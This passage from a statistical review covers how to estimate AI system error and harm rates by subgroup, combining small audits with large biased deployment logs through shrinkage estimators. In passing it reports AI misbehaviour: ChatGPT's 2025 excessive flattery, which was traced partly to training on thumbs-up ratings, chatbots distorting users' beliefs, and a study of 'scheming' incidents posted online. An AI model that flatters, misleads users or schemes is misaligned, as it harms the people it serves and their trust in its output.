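The most recent test separates the effect of pooling from the effect of a better target. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used 9,324 benchmark questions that Microsoft's language model phi-4 had answered. They estimated the model's accuracy on 34 types of task from five benchmarks. Each sample contained a tenth of the questions, about 27 per task type. The table gives the root mean squared error, a typical distance between the estimated and true accuracy.

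| Target | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None (separate rates) | 8.2 |
| One pooled rate | 8.0 |
| Overall and benchmark effects | 7.8 |
| Prediction from earlier models' results | 6.8 |
| Earlier models' results plus benchmark effects | 6.5 |

Pooling toward one rate reduced the typical error by only about 2%, probably because phi-4's accuracy varied across task types by far more than the noise, so the formula moved the estimates only slightly toward that rate. (The researchers excluded one task type because phi-4 had answered every question in it correctly.) The best predictor in the table was the share of earlier language models that had answered each type of question correctly. It explained much more of the variation between task types, so the formula could safely move the estimates further toward its predictions.

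A good target must accurately reflect the differences between subgroups, and predicting individual cases well doesn't guarantee that. Kawano and colleagues also tried targets based on the answers of a single earlier model. A small general-purpose model and a maths specialist predicted phi-4's individual answers about equally well, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.31, but the general model cut the typical error to 7.2 points and the specialist only to 7.8. The specialist was good at maths tasks and poor at following instructions, so its averages misrepresented which tasks were hard for phi-4. Adding benchmark effects corrected part of that distortion.

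Better targets also matter less as the audit grows. The best predictor reduced the typical error by 18% when 10% of the questions were sampled, and by 6% when 30% were sampled.

Other recent proposals also replace the single pooled rate with more structured estimates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) groups a model's tasks into domains and shares information only between subdomains of the same domain. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies partial pooling to individual test items. It stops testing an item early when the model behaves consistently on it. This makes sample sizes very uneven, and pooling tends to help most when they are.

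An evaluator in the field has no full dataset for checking which target is best, so Kawano and colleagues propose a version of cross-validation that corrects for the noise in the held-out cases. They tested it on 68,371 user ratings of chatbot replies, with seven candidate estimators, most of which also used an automated judge. With a 10% sample, choosing an estimator by the corrected score worked about as well as choosing by ordinary cross-validation. The corrected score was much better at estimating the chosen estimator's error, which matters when deciding whether an audit was big enough. It overstated that error by only 7% on average, while ordinary cross-validation made the error look four times as large as it was.

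### Disparities that look too small

Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap's estimates are biased toward less disparity, because the method pulls subgroup rates toward a coarser average. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a system is fairer than it is. Other shrinkage methods carry the same risk. In a speech-recognition dataset with 105 speakers, Herlihy and colleagues found the highest error rates for Black men and the lowest for white women, and structured regression moved both groups' rates toward the mean. The rates moved further when the researchers counted speakers instead of audio snippets, because this made the groups smaller.

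In the running example, the empirical Bayes estimate of the standard deviation of the true rates is about 2.4 percentage points. The audited rates exaggerate the differences between subgroups, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, while the rates shrunk toward the pooled rate understate them, with a standard deviation of only 1.7. The gap between the highest and lowest shrunken rates therefore isn't a good estimate of the gap between the highest and lowest true rates.

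Khodak and colleagues recommend looking at confidence intervals as well as estimates. Herlihy and colleagues reasoned similarly about the false negative rates in the diabetes data. They detected no variation between subgroups, but because the intervals were very wide, they attributed this result to the sample size and did not conclude that the system treated the subgroups equally.

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, based the main decisions on unshrunken scores with intervals and used shrinkage only as a secondary analysis. The audit covered 158 subgroups of intensive-care patients. A subgroup scored high if two models that predict deaths differed in accuracy on it and many of its patients died. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, but were too few for a firm finding. Only the broader subgroup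 of all heart patients had both a clear result and enough data. Using unshrunken scores avoids hiding an extreme subgroup behind an average, but the evaluator must still decide what to do about the older heart patients. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* lists borrowing information "without erasing rare groups" as an open problem.

### Error rates and harms

Most of these tests measured error rates rather than harm rates. For example, a wrong guess about a person's income in a census file harms nobody. The false negative rate in the diabetes data comes closest to a harm rate, because a patient whom the system fails to refer may go without care, but the referral programme was hypothetical.

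Harms are also usually rarer than errors, and the tests provide little evidence about very low rates. Kawano and colleagues excluded a task type from the scoring whenever its sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because its estimated variance was then zero. With phi-4, this affected fewer than one of the 34 task types per sample on average. But in an audit of a harm with a true rate of 2%, a subgroup with 27 cases would show no harm 58% of the time, so a harm auditor would often face the situation that the tests exclude.

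The smallest subgroups were often missing as well. Khodak and colleagues excluded any with fewer than 40 cases in the full dataset, and Fogliato and colleagues dropped those with fewer than 20 from their tabular tests. The exclusions are understandable, because an estimate can't be checked against an unreliable reference value. As a result, though, the evidence on small subgroups mostly concerns ones that are small in the sample but reasonably large in the full data.

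Even for the subgroups that remain, the "truth" is only the average in the dataset. If a subgroup has 40 cases and an error rate of 20%, that rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points as an estimate for the population those cases represent. The dataset may also differ systematically from the people who will use the system. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that subgroup comparisons can be invalid when patients' characteristics or outcomes affect which cases enter the data, unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about that selection. They also show that equal error rates are an unreliable sign of fairness. Outcomes are often easier to predict in some subgroups than in others, so even a model that predicts as well as possible for every subgroup will usually have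 different error rates across them.

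## How much is a very large but biased log worth?

In those tests, every case in the full dataset had a label the researchers could treat as the truth. A deployment log's labels aren't that reliable, and adding records doesn't remove the bias. In the running example, the log's overall harm rate is 2.5% and the audit's is 6%. If 6% is right, the log's 300,000 records are worth about as much as 46 audited cases.

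Bias can enter a log at three stages. Some use of the system never gets into the log, some harms leave no record there, and the person or program judging the recorded cases makes mistakes. An evaluator needs to know which stage introduced the bias, because fixing one usually doesn't fix the others. For instance, reweighting a log to match the real mix of users doesn't recover harms that nobody reported.

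### Who and what gets into the log

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. Users let researchers collect their chats in exchange for free access to the chatbot, so the log probably contains few people who want to keep their conversations private. The released version also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. This omission may matter little for a study of what people use ChatGPT for, but an evaluator who used the same file to estimate how often a chatbot produces abuse would get a rate near zero, however many conversations the file contained.

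A company's own log doesn't depend on volunteers, but it covers only that company's users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs or take over their moral judgments or personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. A log with a different mix of topics would therefore give a different overall rate, even if Claude behaved identically. The researchers screened out conversations in which the user had malicious intentions, so their figures don't cover harms to those users' targets.

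### Which harms leave a record

Even a complete record of conversations omits what people do afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a likely lower bound, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to the chat to say so. The interval accounts only for sampling noise, so the true rate may well be above it.

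User ratings can miss harms and even make them look like good outcomes. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they often regretted. An evaluator who counted each thumbs-down as a harm would therefore find some of the harms that users noticed, but would count many misled users as satisfied.

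Many users don't give feedback, partly because of how products are designed. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 AI products and features that asked for feedback and found that the form was often hard to find. They also note that OpenAI named a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one cause of ChatGPT's excessive flattery in 2025. Training a system on the same ratings that a company uses to monitor harm may encourage the harms that the ratings miss.

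Written reports contain more detail, and they can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, use the flattery episode as an example. Users posted so many complaints about an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. But the problem affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming posts. Dai and colleagues point out that a flaw affecting only a small group of users may never attract that kind of attention, and that posts cannot establish how common a problem is without data on total use.

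*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI misbehaviour based on posts on X, notes that many professional developers can't share transcripts for confidentiality reasons, and that less technical users may not realise they have seen anything unusual. The recorded incidents are therefore likely to be dramatic ones that happened to technically literate people. This is a serious problem for comparing subgroups, since technical literacy probably varies with age and other attributes that define the subgroups.

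A file made up only of harm reports doesn't show how many people used the product. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, 95 first-hand and 90 about someone else. Under-18s account for 13 of the reports, or 7%, but this isn't their harm rate. If they also make up 7% of users and are as likely as adults to report a harm, their harm rate is the same as that of adults. If they are half as likely to report a harm, their rate is about twice as high. The share also depends on who does the reporting, since under-18s account for 12 of the 95 first-hand reports but only 1 of the 90 about someone else.

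### Mistakes in judging the recorded cases

Companies often use automated judges to search their logs for harms that users don't report. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat, and the figures measure distress rather than harm caused by the chatbot. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

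The reason is simple arithmetic. If p is the true rate, then

recorded rate = p × (share of harms caught) + (1 − p) × (share of harmless cases flagged)

Suppose an automated judge catches 80% of harms and wrongly flags one harmless case in a thousand. At a true rate of 0.07%, it records 0.16%, more than double the true rate, and nearly two thirds of the flagged cases are false alarms. At a true rate of 6%, the same judge records only 4.9%. So a log can overstate rare harms and understate common ones even when the judge's error rates stay the same.

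Automated judges also miss cases that users might notice. OpenAI notes in a separate post that signs of risk can be subtle or spread across many messages. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations before a larger one rated the rest. In their checks, the small model wrongly discarded just over 10% of the relevant conversations.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, which limits audits as well as logs. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether chatbot replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were acceptable. An audit of such harms probably needs several reviewers per case before an evaluator can treat its rates as unbiased.

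### Audit-equivalent size

The evaluator can express a log's bias as a number of audited cases. Suppose the log has so many records that its rate has no sampling noise left. Its mean squared error is then b², the square of its bias, while that of an audit of n random cases is p(1 − p)/n. The two are equal when n is the log's audit-equivalent size:

n = p(1 − p)/b²

For the running example as a whole, p is 6% and b is 3.5 percentage points, so n = 0.0564/0.001225, or about 46. The log's estimate also has some variance, but this soon stops mattering as the log grows. With the same bias, the first 100 records would be worth about 38 audited cases, the first 1,000 about 45, and all 300,000 about 46.

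The next table gives the figures by subgroup, treating the audited rates as the true ones.

| Subgroup | Audited rate | Logged rate | Log's bias, in points | Audit-equivalent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1.0% | −1.0 | 196 |
| B | 4% | 2.0% | −2.0 | 96 |
| C | 5% | 2.5% | −2.5 | 76 |
| D | 6% | 3.0% | −3.0 | 63 |
| E | 7% | 3.5% | −3.5 | 53 |
| F | 12% | 3.0% | −9.0 | 13 |
| All | 6% | 2.5% | −3.5 | 46 |

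The log is worth the least for F, the subgroup with the highest audited harm rate. Its 50,000 records on F are worth about 13 audited cases, and the evaluator already has 100 audited cases for F.

These sizes are rough because the evaluator knows the bias only through the audit. F's true rate could plausibly be from 6.4% to 20%, so the log could be worth from 52 audited cases down to 6. For each of the other five subgroups, the logged rate lies inside the audit's 95% interval, so that subgroup's audit alone can't rule out that the log is exactly right.

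Audit-equivalent size can also overstate a log's value when harms are rare. If a log never records any harm, its bias is equal in size to the true rate p, so its audit-equivalent size is (1 − p)/p. That is about 7 cases at a rate of 12%, but 999 at a rate of 0.1%. The size is so large at 0.1% because the log's estimate of zero has a small squared error, yet such a log tells an evaluator nothing about whether the harm is happening. For rare harms, it makes sense to also check what share of known harms the log records.

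### Meng's analysis of big samples

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the same kind of figure for large samples that nobody drew at random. Give each person in the population a 1 if they are in the sample and a 0 if they aren't. The sample average misses the population average by exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the quantity of interest. The share of the population in the sample is f, and σ is the quantity's standard deviation. The equation is pure algebra and needs no assumptions about how people entered the sample. For a yes-or-no quantity such as harm, σ² is p(1 − p). Dividing σ² by the squared error therefore gives the audit-equivalent size again, now in the form

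n = f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

A tiny correlation between being in a sample and the outcome being measured can make a huge sample no more accurate than a small random one. Meng estimated from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between responding and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. By the same equation, if the running example's log held 1% of all use, a correlation of −0.015 between being harmed and being in the log could make a 6% harm rate look like 2.5%.

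Random sampling keeps ρ at around 1/√N for a population of N people. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. Meng concluded that, for a given ρ, the error measured in conventional standard errors grows with √N. An analyst who trusts the usual confidence interval will therefore be most misled about the largest groups. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this pattern in a survey on the 2024 election. Trump's results were within the usual margin of error in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but the error exceeded ten standard errors in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas.

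Statisticians have used the term "effective sample size" in another sense for decades, which can cause confusion. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), which applies Meng's measure to estimates for small areas, explains that the older measure accounts for the extra variance from unequal weights but not for selection bias. A dashboard could correctly show a huge effective sample size in the older sense for a log that is worth 13 audited cases.

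Meng's equation covers only the first stage of bias, because it assumes the recorded values are right. If a log contains every conversation, f is 1 and the equation gives an error of zero, even if half of the harmed users never reported anything. The formula p(1 − p)/b² still works, because it doesn't depend on where the bias comes from. Meng points out that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, since the inclusion indicator is 1 for everyone in it. The evaluator needs outside information, which an audit provides.

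### The vaccine surveys

Researchers had an unusual chance to measure this kind of bias in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, because governments were counting the vaccinations. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared three surveys with the official US figures for first doses among adults. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000, overestimated it by 14 points. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points.

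Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were worth fewer than 10 from a random sample. The formula above gives a similar figure of about 9, since p(1 − p) is about 0.25 for a rate near one half, and 0.25/0.17² is about 9. The same calculation gives about 13 random responses for Household Pulse and about 140 for the small panel.

Surveys outside the US also had large errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India the Facebook survey, with about 25,000 responses at a time, was off by 37 points on average, while a survey about a tenth of the size was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points among adults under 60. Seven of the eight earliest surveys were too low, with a median error of 2.6 points, but most of the significant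 errors across all the surveys were overestimates. A correction based on the bias in spring 2021 would therefore often have moved estimates from later that year in the wrong direction.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from researchers behind the Facebook survey, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination but argues that its main purpose was to detect sudden changes and compare small areas. For deciding where to send resources, it puts the survey's effective size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The same data can be worth fewer than 10 responses for one purpose and thousands for another, because a bias that is the same everywhere cancels out when places are compared.

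The argument depends on the bias staying constant over time. The share of the rated Claude conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the conversations had become more harmful, whether users had become more willing to reveal their problems, or whether different users were leaving ratings.

### Bias that is the same in every subgroup

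If the log is wrong by the same amount in every subgroup, the evaluator needs to estimate only one number to correct it, and can use all 600 audited cases to do so. In the running example, the evaluator would add 3.5 points to every logged rate. If the log instead misses the same share of harms in every subgroup, the evaluator should multiply every logged rate by 2.4, the ratio of the overall audited rate to the overall logged rate.

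| Subgroup | Audited rate | Logged rate | Log + 3.5 points | Log × 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| B | 4% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| C | 5% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| D | 6% | 3.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| E | 7% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| F | 12% | 3.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |

Multiplying the logged rates by a shared factor fits A to E better, as one would expect if the main problem is that users don't report harms. If the main problem were false alarms from an automated judge, adding or subtracting a constant would make more sense, because false alarms would raise every group's rate by roughly the same number of points. Neither correction can separate F from D, because the two have the same logged rate. If F's users report their harms half as often as everyone else, a shared correction won't account for that difference.

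Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, measured how much of a real log's bias was shared across categories. They used KuaiRand, a public dataset from a short-video app that occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a fixed pool. These random insertions act like an audit of the ordinary recommendation log. For each of 38 video categories, the researchers compared the average fraction of a video that people watched (from 0 to 1) between the log and the random insertions.

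Both sources covered the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, but the average was 0.336 in the production log and 0.133 under random insertion. Matching users and videos therefore left a large bias, because the recommender had still chosen who saw each video in the production log, and when. The production log's category averages differed from those under random insertion by 0.1935 on average. Removing the difference in overall level reduced this error to 0.0491, so about three quarters of it came from a bias that the categories shared.

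The researchers then tested whether corrections would last by estimating them from nine days of data in April 2022 and applying them, unchanged, to the first eight days of May.

| Correction to the production averages | Average error in May |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1853 |
| One shared correction | 0.0531 |
| A separate correction for each category | 0.0251 |

One shared correction removed most of the error, and separate corrections halved the remaining error. The separate corrections also improved the ranking of categories, which a shared correction cannot change. The corrected top ten included nine of the ten categories with the highest averages under random insertion.

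This is encouraging for correcting logs, but the study measured watch time, not harm. It also covered a single platform, tested only users who returned, and used a test period immediately after the one used for the corrections. Unlike in a harm audit, the random sample was larger than the log. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues had 467,919 random insertions and 180,645 production records, because the public dataset contains only a slice of the production log. They had about 12,000 random cases per category, enough to estimate a separate correction for most categories quite precisely.

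Separate corrections help much less with 100 audited cases per subgroup. F's correction would be the audited rate minus the logged rate, or 9 points. Adding that to the logged rate just gives the audited rate of 12% again, so the log adds no information. Separate corrections can help when the evaluator applies them to a later period, as Zhang and colleagues did, but F's correction would still have a standard error of more than 3 points.

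The audit doesn't clearly show that the log's bias differs between subgroups. The gaps between the audited and logged rates range from 1 to 9 points, and their squared deviations from the average gap add up to 40 squared points. If the bias were 3.5 points in every subgroup, noise in the audit alone would produce a sum of about 28 on average, and a sum of at least 40 about one time in five. The 600 audited cases do show that the log is too low overall, since the gap of 3.5 points is more than three times its standard error. But the weight that F's logged rate deserves depends on whether the log is especially bad for F, which is much less certain.

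## How should the audit and the log be weighted?

Suppose the auditors drew their 600 cases independently of the log, so that chance errors in the audited rates are unrelated to those in the logged rates. The evaluator then has an audited rate and a logged rate for each subgroup and must decide how much weight to give each. For subgroup F, the combined estimate could be anywhere from 3% to 12%, depending on the weights.

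Most of the work on this problem comes from medicine, where the equivalent of the audit is a small randomised trial and the equivalent of the log is a large observational study, in which patients and doctors chose the treatment. The trial gives unbiased but noisy estimates of the treatment's effect, while the observational study gives precise but biased ones.

### Inverse-variance weighting

The textbook way to combine two unbiased estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. F's audited rate has a variance of 5.64 squared points, using the pooled rate as before, and its logged rate has a variance of about 0.006. The log therefore gets 99.9% of the weight, and the auditors' 12 harms have almost no effect on the combined estimate for F, which is 3.0% with a nominal standard error of less than a tenth of a point. Collecting more log records would give the log even more weight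 by reducing its variance, but would not reduce its bias.

This method is the best available if the log has no bias. But Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, point out that its mean squared error grows without limit as the bias grows, and they advise against using it when the bias is unknown.

### The best weight for a known bias

The remedy is to count the bias as part of the log's error. Let s² be the variance of the audited rate, v² the variance of the logged rate and b the log's bias. If the log gets a weight of λ and the audit gets the rest, the mean squared error is

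(1 − λ)²s² + λ²(v² + b²)

which is lowest when

λ = s² / (s² + v² + b²)

This is inverse weighting again, with the log's mean squared error in place of its variance. At the best weight, the error is lower than the audit's by exactly the fraction λ. So if the evaluator knows how large the bias is, even a badly biased log helps a little. (An evaluator who also knew its direction could simply subtract it.)

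The audit-equivalent sizes from the running example give the same weights. A's log is equivalent to 196 audited cases and A has 100 actual ones, so its log should get 66% of the weight (196/296). F's log is equivalent to 13 cases and should get 12%, which would put F's combined estimate at about 11%. However, calculating these weights requires assuming that the audited rates are the true ones, which the evaluator can't do when the goal is to improve on them.

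### Estimating the bias from the gaps

The evaluator can observe the gap between each audited rate and its logged rate. Over repeated audits, the square of that gap averages s² + v² + b², the denominator of the best weight. The evaluator can therefore use the squared gap as the denominator without observing b.

The formula works badly for a single subgroup. A's gap is 1 point, so its squared gap is 1, and the formula would give A's log a weight of 564%. No cleverer rule fully solves the problem, because Stein's guarantee doesn't cover a single quantity. Both *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) and *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) point this out.

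With several subgroups, the evaluator can average the squared gaps. In the running example the gaps are 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 9 points, so their squares average 18.9. Noise in the audit accounts for 5.6 of that. The remaining 13.3 is the average squared bias, which makes the typical bias about 3.6 points. The evaluator still doesn't know the bias in any one subgroup, but the formula for the weight uses only the typical size.

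Green and Strawderman built an estimator on this idea in 1991. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, give it in a form equivalent to

estimate = logged rate + (1 − (K − 2)s²/S₀) × (audited rate − logged rate)

where S₀ is the sum of the squared gaps. This is James and Stein's formula with the logged rates as the targets. Since the log is independent of the audit, it is as good as a target that somebody fixed in advance, and the original guarantee carries over, however biased the log is. The formula doesn't even use the log's variance. The protection has a price, though: if the biases are very small, inverse-variance weighting does better.

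In the running example, the log gets a weight of 4 × 5.64/113.5, or 0.20, and F moves from 12% to 10.2%.

F strongly affects that weight because it supplies 81 of the 113.5 squared points. Without F, the same formula would give the log a weight of 0.52 for the other five subgroups. One badly recorded subgroup therefore makes the log less useful for the others, and if the audit is right, F's own estimated rate still moves almost two points in the wrong direction.

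### Removing the common offset

All six Green-Strawderman estimates are lower than the audited rates, and they average 5.3% instead of 6%. This is a defect, because the 600 audited cases give good evidence that the log's rates are too low overall.

The defect comes from the model behind the estimator, which assumes that the biases vary around zero. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) uses a similar model to combine several observational studies of one effect, and explicitly assumes that each study may be biased but that the biases average to zero. That may be reasonable for a varied collection of studies, but it is a poor assumption for a log whose main problem is unreported harms, because missing reports always lower the rate.

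It is better to correct the log first and then shrink toward the corrected figures. Adding the overall difference of 3.5 points to every logged rate reduces the sum of squared gaps from 113.5 to 40. As with shrinking toward the average, K − 2 becomes K − 3, because the correction comes from the same audit. The audited rates keep

1 − 3 × 5.64/40 = 0.58

of their distance from the corrected log. F's corrected log rate is 6.5%, so its estimate is 6.5 + 0.58 × 5.5, or 9.7%.

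The table also shows the result of multiplying the log by 2.4 instead. Its last row gives the total error in squared points, estimated by Stein's method.

| Subgroup | Audited rate | Shrunk toward raw log | Shrunk toward log + 3.5 | Shrunk toward log × 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| B | 4% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| C | 5% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| D | 6% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
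| E | 7% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| F | 12% | 10.2% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| Estimated total error | 33.8 | 29.4 | 26.7 | 23.7 |

Shrinking toward the audit's own average had an estimated error of 28.9. By this measure, the raw log is a slightly worse target than the audit's average, and the corrected log is a better one. The differences are small for an estimate based on six subgroups. An evaluator who tries several targets and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error will also be too optimistic about its accuracy.

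In the last column, multiplying the log's figures by 2.4 makes them agree closely with the audit for A to E, so the formula raises the log's weight to 60%. It applies the same weight to F, the one subgroup where the two sources clearly disagree. Closer agreement in the other subgroups therefore moves F's estimate further toward the log's figure, which may be wrong.

### Subgroups with different variances

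The formulas so far assume that every audited rate has the same variance, which is rarely true. Calculated from each subgroup's own audited rate, the variance is 1.96 squared percentage points for A and 10.56 for F.

Green, Strawderman and two co-authors published two versions of the estimator for this situation in 2005. The first moves every subgroup's audit estimate toward its log estimate by the same fraction of the gap between them. To calculate that fraction, it divides each squared gap by its variance and adds up the results. This version dominates the audit alone if errors in precisely measured subgroups count for more. The second version dominates the audit alone under the ordinary sum of squared errors but, like most estimators with that guarantee, moves the estimates for precisely measured subgroups furthest.

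Rosenman, Basse and colleagues derived two alternatives by choosing a form for the weights and then minimising an unbiased estimate of the total error. One uses a common fraction, the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the squared gaps. The other makes the fraction proportional to each subgroup's variance, so noisy subgroups rely more on the log. Applied to the raw log in the running example, the methods give:

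| Estimator | How far A moves | How far F moves | Estimate for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Strawderman (equal variances) | 20% | 20% | 10.2% |
| Green et al., first version | 29% | 29% | 9.4% |
| Green et al., second version | 97% | 18% | 10.4% |
| Rosenman et al., common fraction | 29% | 29% | 9.4% |
| Rosenman et al., variance-weighted | 4% | 24% | 9.9% |

The second Green version almost completely replaces A's audited rate with the logged one. The variance-weighted version has a different drawback for harm rates. When subgroups have equal sample sizes, those with the most observed harm have the highest estimated variance, so their estimates move furthest toward the logged rates.

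Rosenman, Basse and colleagues proved that their common-fraction estimator dominates the trial alone if no subgroup accounts for more than a quarter of the total variance. This requires at least four subgroups, and more if the variances are very uneven. For the variance-weighted estimator, the same limit applies to the squared variances. In the running example, subgroup F has 32% of the total variance and 49% of the total squared variance, so neither condition holds. The estimators might still reduce the error there, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In a proportional audit like the one on the diabetes data, a single subgroup of six patients could easily have enough variance to violate them.

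The proofs also treat the variances as known. If an auditor finds no harm in a subgroup, the subgroup's estimated variance is zero, and both Green formulas divide by that variance. Calculating every variance from the pooled rate avoids this. The variances then differ only because of sample size, so a subgroup's estimate doesn't move further just because the auditor found more harm there.

The gain from these estimators depends mainly on the quality of the biased source. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues simulated a trial of 1,000 people and an observational study of 10,000, with either six or 20 subgroups. Without adjustment for differences between treated and untreated people, the observational study's error was about 50 times the trial's with six subgroups and 15 times with 20. Combining the two sources reduced error by only about 1% and 5%, respectively, compared with the trial alone. Reweighting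 the observational data on measured characteristics raised those reductions to about 25% and 40%. The formulas were the same before and after reweighting, so removing a log's known biases probably helps more than choosing carefully among estimators.

### Shrinking twice

An evaluator can also shrink the combined estimate a second time, toward a central value. Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, model the true effects as normal with mean zero and variance η², and the biases as normal with mean zero and variance γ². The resulting estimate is

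a × (λ × log + (1 − λ) × audit)

with λ = s²/(s² + v² + γ²), the familiar weight. The extra factor a is less than 1 and pulls the result toward zero. It is close to 1 if the true effects are large compared with the remaining noise.

Zero is a sensible value to shrink treatment effects toward, because many treatments do little and their effects can be positive or negative. Harm rates can't be negative, so pulling all of them toward zero will understate harm. If the evaluator estimates γ² from the gaps, the published formula gives 8.5% for F and lowers the average of the six subgroups from 6% to 4.5%.

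Other versions of the method do much worse on this log. Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix offer four ways to estimate the two variances. Two of them, including maximum likelihood, estimate the bias by comparing the overall size of the biased and unbiased figures. In their model, bias unrelated to the true effects makes the biased figures larger on average (in squared size). But this log misses half of all harms, so its figures are smaller than the audit's. Both versions therefore estimate that there is no bias, give the log nearly all the weight and put F at 3.0%.

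To use double shrinkage for harms, an evaluator should therefore correct the log's overall level, shrink toward the pooled rate instead of zero, and estimate the bias from the gaps. This gives an estimate of 7.7% for F, the lowest of any reasonable method so far. Both shrinkage steps lower F's estimate, and neither includes the correction for having only six subgroups.

### The Women's Health Initiative simulations

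The main test of these estimators on real data uses the Women's Health Initiative, a study begun in 1991 of hormone therapy after menopause. It had a randomised trial of 16,608 women and an observational part with 53,054 comparable women, about a third of whom took the same hormones. Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix estimated the effect of the therapy on coronary heart disease in each subgroup. They treated the results of the full trial as the truth, and repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 or 8,000 women from it, along with new samples from the observational part.

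They divided the women into subgroups in seven ways, with between two and 30 subgroups each time, using age, history of cardiovascular disease and the amount of sunlight where the women lived. The researchers chose sunlight because it should be clinically irrelevant. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a percentage of the error from the small trial alone, averaged over 1,000 simulations.

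| Method | 1,000 women, 30 subgroups | 8,000 women, 30 subgroups | 8,000 women, range over all seven divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational data alone | 51% | 157% | 83–233% |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 46% | 67% | 49–102% |
| Green et al., first version | 51% | 67% | 59–100% |
| Green et al., second version | 80% | 95% | 81–100% |
| Rosenman et al., common fraction | 51% | 78% | 62–87% |
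| Rosenman et al., variance-weighted | 51% | 147% | 62–147% |
| Double shrinkage, four versions | 19–20% | 38–41% | 25–72% |

Combining the sources usually helped. But with 8,000 women, the variance-weighted estimator did worse than the trial alone in five of the seven divisions, probably because the variances were very unequal and a few noisy subgroups determined how far the estimates for all the others moved. The common-fraction estimator never did worse than the trial, so it seems safer.

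Inverse-variance weighting did surprisingly well, especially in the small trials, where it beat most of the more careful methods. The researchers had already adjusted the observational data for known differences between the women, and the remaining bias was small compared with the noise in a trial of 1,000 women. In the running example, the typical bias of 3.6 points is larger than the audit's standard error of 2.4, so an evaluator shouldn't expect the same result. The typical bias is that large only because of subgroup F; for the other five subgroups it is about 0.9 points.

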